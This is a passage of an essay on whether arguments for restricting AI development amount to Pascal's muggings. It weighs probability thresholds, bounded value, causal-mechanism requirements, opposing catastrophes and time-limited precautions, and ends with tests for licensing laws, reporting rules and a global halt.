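A government also does not have to believe that the worried forecasters are probably right. Rendall gives the example of a homeowner with two advisers, one of whom puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. If the homeowner thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right, the overall chance of a fire is 0.046% and the policy has an expected value of $230. Buying it is sensible even though it would be a waste of money if the more credible adviser were right.

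### The difference one policy makes

Even if catastrophe is likely, a policy may have almost no chance of preventing it, so the argument for the policy can still be a Pascal's mugging. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or everyone goes to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet, and points out that the 50% chance of hell is not small. You should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

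The same distinction applies to Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, whose scenario involves no magic. A man in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer is developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint.

Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the story about the brewery a probability of one in a million. The pint therefore has one chance in a quadrillion of saving humanity. About ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so the expected benefit is ten lives. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, as Pascal objects, the expected benefit is a tenth of a life, which is still good value for £2. But even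 if the plague were certain, his £2 would have only one chance in a million of making a difference.

Thornley thinks that a person who works on AI safety has a much better chance of making a difference than the man in the alley. Commenters on the post add that policy debates are about what a government or the whole world can do, and governments have far more influence than individuals. Thousands of people who each reduce the risk slightly may also reduce it a great deal together, so it would be foolish for all of them to do nothing because each one's share is tiny.

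The worked table assumes that Hedge has a 4% chance of averting the disaster if takeoff is fast. With a 25% chance of a fast takeoff, Hedge's overall chance of averting the disaster is 1%. At the sceptics' 0.1%, it is 4 in 100,000, which is still well above the level at which airlines take precautions. But if a licensing law had only one chance in 10,000 of averting disaster in a fast takeoff, and the chance of such a takeoff were 0.1%, the law would have one chance in 10 million of making a difference, and its supporters couldn't defend it just by saying that the stakes are high.

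### Would the reasoning justify any restriction?

After Pascal buys the pint, Balfour's mugger then tells him that every choice he makes has some tiny effect on humanity's survival. Driving to one grocery shop, for example, takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If the stakes are high enough, Pascal must spend his life working out which errands are least likely to cause extinction.

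Expected value leads to this result only if the stakes can grow without limit. If the stakes are finite, every policy has a break-even point. Suppose a government values each of the roughly 8 billion people alive today at $10 million, the figure US agencies use for an American life. Human extinction would then cost $80 quadrillion. A halt to AI development that cost the world $10 trillion would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000.

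That threshold is low. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% should accept the halt if it removed more than an eighth of that risk and no other policy could do the same with less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a modest probability can support drastic measures when billions of lives are at stake. But the assessment must count any deaths caused by delaying medical advances as harms of the halt, and credit the halt only with reducing the risk that less harmful policies would leave in place.

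Maximin is more open to the charge of being a Pascal's mugging because it ignores probabilities. If the global halt is an option, maximin picks it whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 90% or one in a quadrillion, and the stakes don't have to grow as the chance shrinks. Someone using maximin would pay Yudkowsky's mugger five dollars if they listed his threat as possible and were sure that paying would avert it. They would not give Bostrom's mugger their wallet, because he offers a reward, and the worst result of accepting is losing the wallet for nothing.

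Someone following minimax regret would pay both muggers, because they would regret wrongly refusing astronomically more than losing five dollars or a wallet. The strong precautionary principle has a similar weakness, because critics can block a system by describing any disaster that its developers can't rule out.

Users of these rules therefore need a way to exclude far-fetched disasters. Philosophers have proposed several, along with other kinds of limit.

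### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in 1714 that very improbable cases "must be neglected". A threshold of one in a million would let Pascal keep his wallet and his £2, but a government would still have to consider a 0.1% chance of a disastrous takeoff.

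*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the simple version fails because almost any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. A government could divide that 0.1% chance among 2,000 equally likely versions of the takeoff that differ in the date and the company responsible. Each would have a probability of one in 2 million, so the government would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties.

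Under the repaired rule, we would still give Thornley's stranger the wallet. Heaven and hell each have a probability of about 50%, so neither is negligible, and the tiny change the stranger promises still counts in full. To keep the wallet, we would have to ignore tiny changes in probability as well as tiny probabilities. But suppose a government could adopt 10,000 safeguards, each of which lowers the risk by one in 2 million. If it ignored tiny changes and considered the safeguards separately, it would reject every one, although together they would lower the risk by half a percentage point.

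Any threshold is also partly arbitrary. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post that tries to define one formally, concedes this. A threshold does not answer the other charge either, because once a fast takeoff is probable enough to count, its stakes count in full, and a large enough *k* still leads to a global halt.

### Limiting how much is at stake

Bostrom's Pascal believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If he thought that no number of days could be worth more than a trillion, a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of the mugger's reward would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day, so he would keep his wallet.

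A government can also limit the stakes by counting only people alive today, but paying the mugger can still be worthwhile. One chance in a quadrillion of saving 8 billion people is worth 8 millionths of a life. At $10 million a life, that comes to $80, so Pascal should still pay the mugger the price of a pint. To refuse, someone who accepts those stakes has to give the mugger's story a much lower probability.

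A strict upper limit on value has odd consequences of its own. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years, with a 99.9% chance of working. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of the ticket working by only about 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

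Every theory has an implausible implication in this story. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up a guaranteed benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of an enormous one. On a timid theory, one of the trades is not worth making, no matter how much it would increase the reward. On any other theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Putting an upper limit on value leads to timidity. Under a timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Such a theory can also make the importance of helping people depend on events that nobody can affect. If the total value of the world has a ceiling, and civilisations in distant galaxies have already brought it close to that ceiling, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

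*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) concludes that we should prefer a tiny chance of a large enough payoff to a certain but modest one. Wilkinson's example compares a charity that is certain to save one person from malaria with research that has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Most people would choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson argues that anyone who does so on principle must turn down attractive trades like the devil's, and may have to accept that which option is better today depends on what happened in ancient Egypt.

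He also thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson's argument shows that avoiding every mugging has drawbacks, but it doesn't follow that governments must act on any tiny probability someone suggests. Unlike the charity donor in his example, officials mostly don't know the probabilities, and a made-up figure of one in a quadrillion could easily be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction.

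### Asking for a causal mechanism

Another approach is to act only on dangers that we have some reason to take seriously besides how bad they would be. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is one version. Rendall draws another from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted people to give priority to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster (different from mere fearful fantasies)". Rendall thinks climate change and nuclear war qualify because researchers understand how they could cause a catastrophe and which actions make one more likely.

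For these few dangers, Rendall would rule out the gamble instead of weighing gains against losses each time. He admits that the rule would become much more restrictive if technology produced many such dangers, but he suggests that the technology might then be the problem. His limit therefore reduces how many dangers can justify a restriction, but not how severe the restriction can be.

Rendall does not discuss AI. A disastrous fast takeoff has a proposed mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research and its makers lose control of the result. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides some evidence for the speedup. We know much more about this risk than Balfour's Pascal knew about the brewery, but much less than physicists know about carbon dioxide.

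Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that demanding good evidence doesn't solve the problem. Someone has to decide how good the evidence must be, and that depends on how much time and money we should spend investigating the danger, which was the original question. The demand can also rule out precautions when they are most useful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. There was no record of past atomic explosions to consult, but Rendall thinks Compton was right to take the risk seriously even if the chance was only about three in a million.

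### Counting catastrophes on both sides

A mugger describes only the disaster that follows from refusing, so the obvious defence is to ask what disaster might follow from agreeing. Rendall takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts to carbon emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarist governments come to power and a nuclear war follows. If both disasters were infinitely bad, we would have no guidance. Because they are finite, we can ask which is more likely, and Rendall is confident that high emissions are the greater danger.

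For AI, the opposing catastrophe is an abuse of centralised control. If we add this "abuse" state to the worked table and multiply the catastrophic payoffs by *k*, Restriction gains 50*k* points relative to Resilience in a fast takeoff and loses slightly more than 1,000*k* points in the abuse state. When *k* is very large, the loss in an ordinary slow takeoff hardly matters and *k* cancels out, so Restriction is better than Resilience only if a fast takeoff is more than 20 times as likely as abuse. With the strong-effect payoffs, the threshold falls to 1.25 times.

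This weakens the claim that high stakes automatically favour restriction. High stakes can equally favour leaving AI alone, and making both catastrophes a thousand times worse would not change which policy is better.

But the opposing stories rarely balance exactly. Balfour's Pascal tries to escape by inventing a danger on the other side. He says the shop away from the diplomatic building uses bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in an aggressive mood. The mugger answers that two far-fetched stories are unlikely to be equally likely, and that when the stakes are vast, the smallest difference in probability decides the choice. In AI policy, a government would have to judge whether a fast takeoff is more than 1.25 times as likely as a lasting abuse of power. That judgement could depend on a hunch, but it is at least the right one to make.

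### Capping the price of precaution

Munthe compares existential risks to black holes. Investigating a danger always leaves some doubt, and if the possible harm outweighs everything else, another study always seems worth paying for. These studies then use up all the time and money available. Munthe challenges those who treat existential risks as urgent to say where they would stop, or else explain why they don't attend mass to avoid eternal torment.

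Häggström replied that there is better evidence for the dangers he worries about than for hell, and that he recommends only moderate efforts to study them. Munthe answered that people who stress the enormous stakes still have to justify recommending only moderate efforts.

Munthe's own answer is to limit what he calls the price of precaution, which includes the cost of the research, any risks the precautions create and the benefits they delay. One way is to look for an option that is "good enough", meaning that doing less would be irresponsible and each further step would become much harder to justify. But he has no general account of what makes an option good enough. He doubts that a compromise between the available options would work, because enormous stakes would pull the compromise towards the most extreme precaution.

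He slightly prefers the practical solution of deciding in advance when a precaution will end. People are more willing to start an ambitious project if it has a clear end, and they tend to keep finding reasons to continue one that doesn't. The exact stopping point can be somewhat arbitrary. For AI, a government could set a budget for safety research or put an expiry date on a restriction.

The drawback is that a government may stop too soon. A restriction could expire a month before the takeoff it was meant to delay, and a research budget could run out just before a breakthrough. Letting officials renew a measure reduces this danger, but each renewal gives supporters another chance to argue that the stakes are too high to stop.

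Expected-value reasoning can also limit spending if each extra dollar does less good than the last. In Jones's model, the optimal safety budgets are large, but spending everything isn't optimal even with human extinction at stake.

### What a restriction has to show

One way to test a proposed restriction is to check how much the case for it depends on inflating the stakes. Under the strong-effect payoffs, someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% should choose Restriction with the payoffs as they stand. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should choose Restriction over Hedge only if the fast-takeoff payoffs are at least 173 times as large. That person might still be right, but would have to defend the larger stakes, not just point to the danger of a takeoff.

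Supporters also need to explain how the restriction would change the outcome of a fast takeoff. For a licensing law, they might show that regulators could detect unlicensed training, that developers abroad would face similar limits, and that the time gained would allow specific safety work. The chance of success can be low, but supporters need evidence for it that doesn't rest on the scale of the disaster. They also need to show that Restriction would do better than the next-best policy, because harm that Hedge would prevent anyway is no reason to choose Restriction.

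Supporters of an AI restriction should apply the same standard of plausibility to the catastrophes it might cause, including an abuse of power over AI, as to those it is meant to prevent. They should also say what would be lost under the restriction, when it would expire and what evidence would justify renewing it.

Reporting rules pass this test easily, because sending a few emails a year takes so little effort that even a small and uncertain benefit justifies them. A temporary limit on the most powerful models could pass if its supporters made a credible case that it would gain useful time. A global halt would need much stronger evidence, including a reason to think that rival governments would comply.
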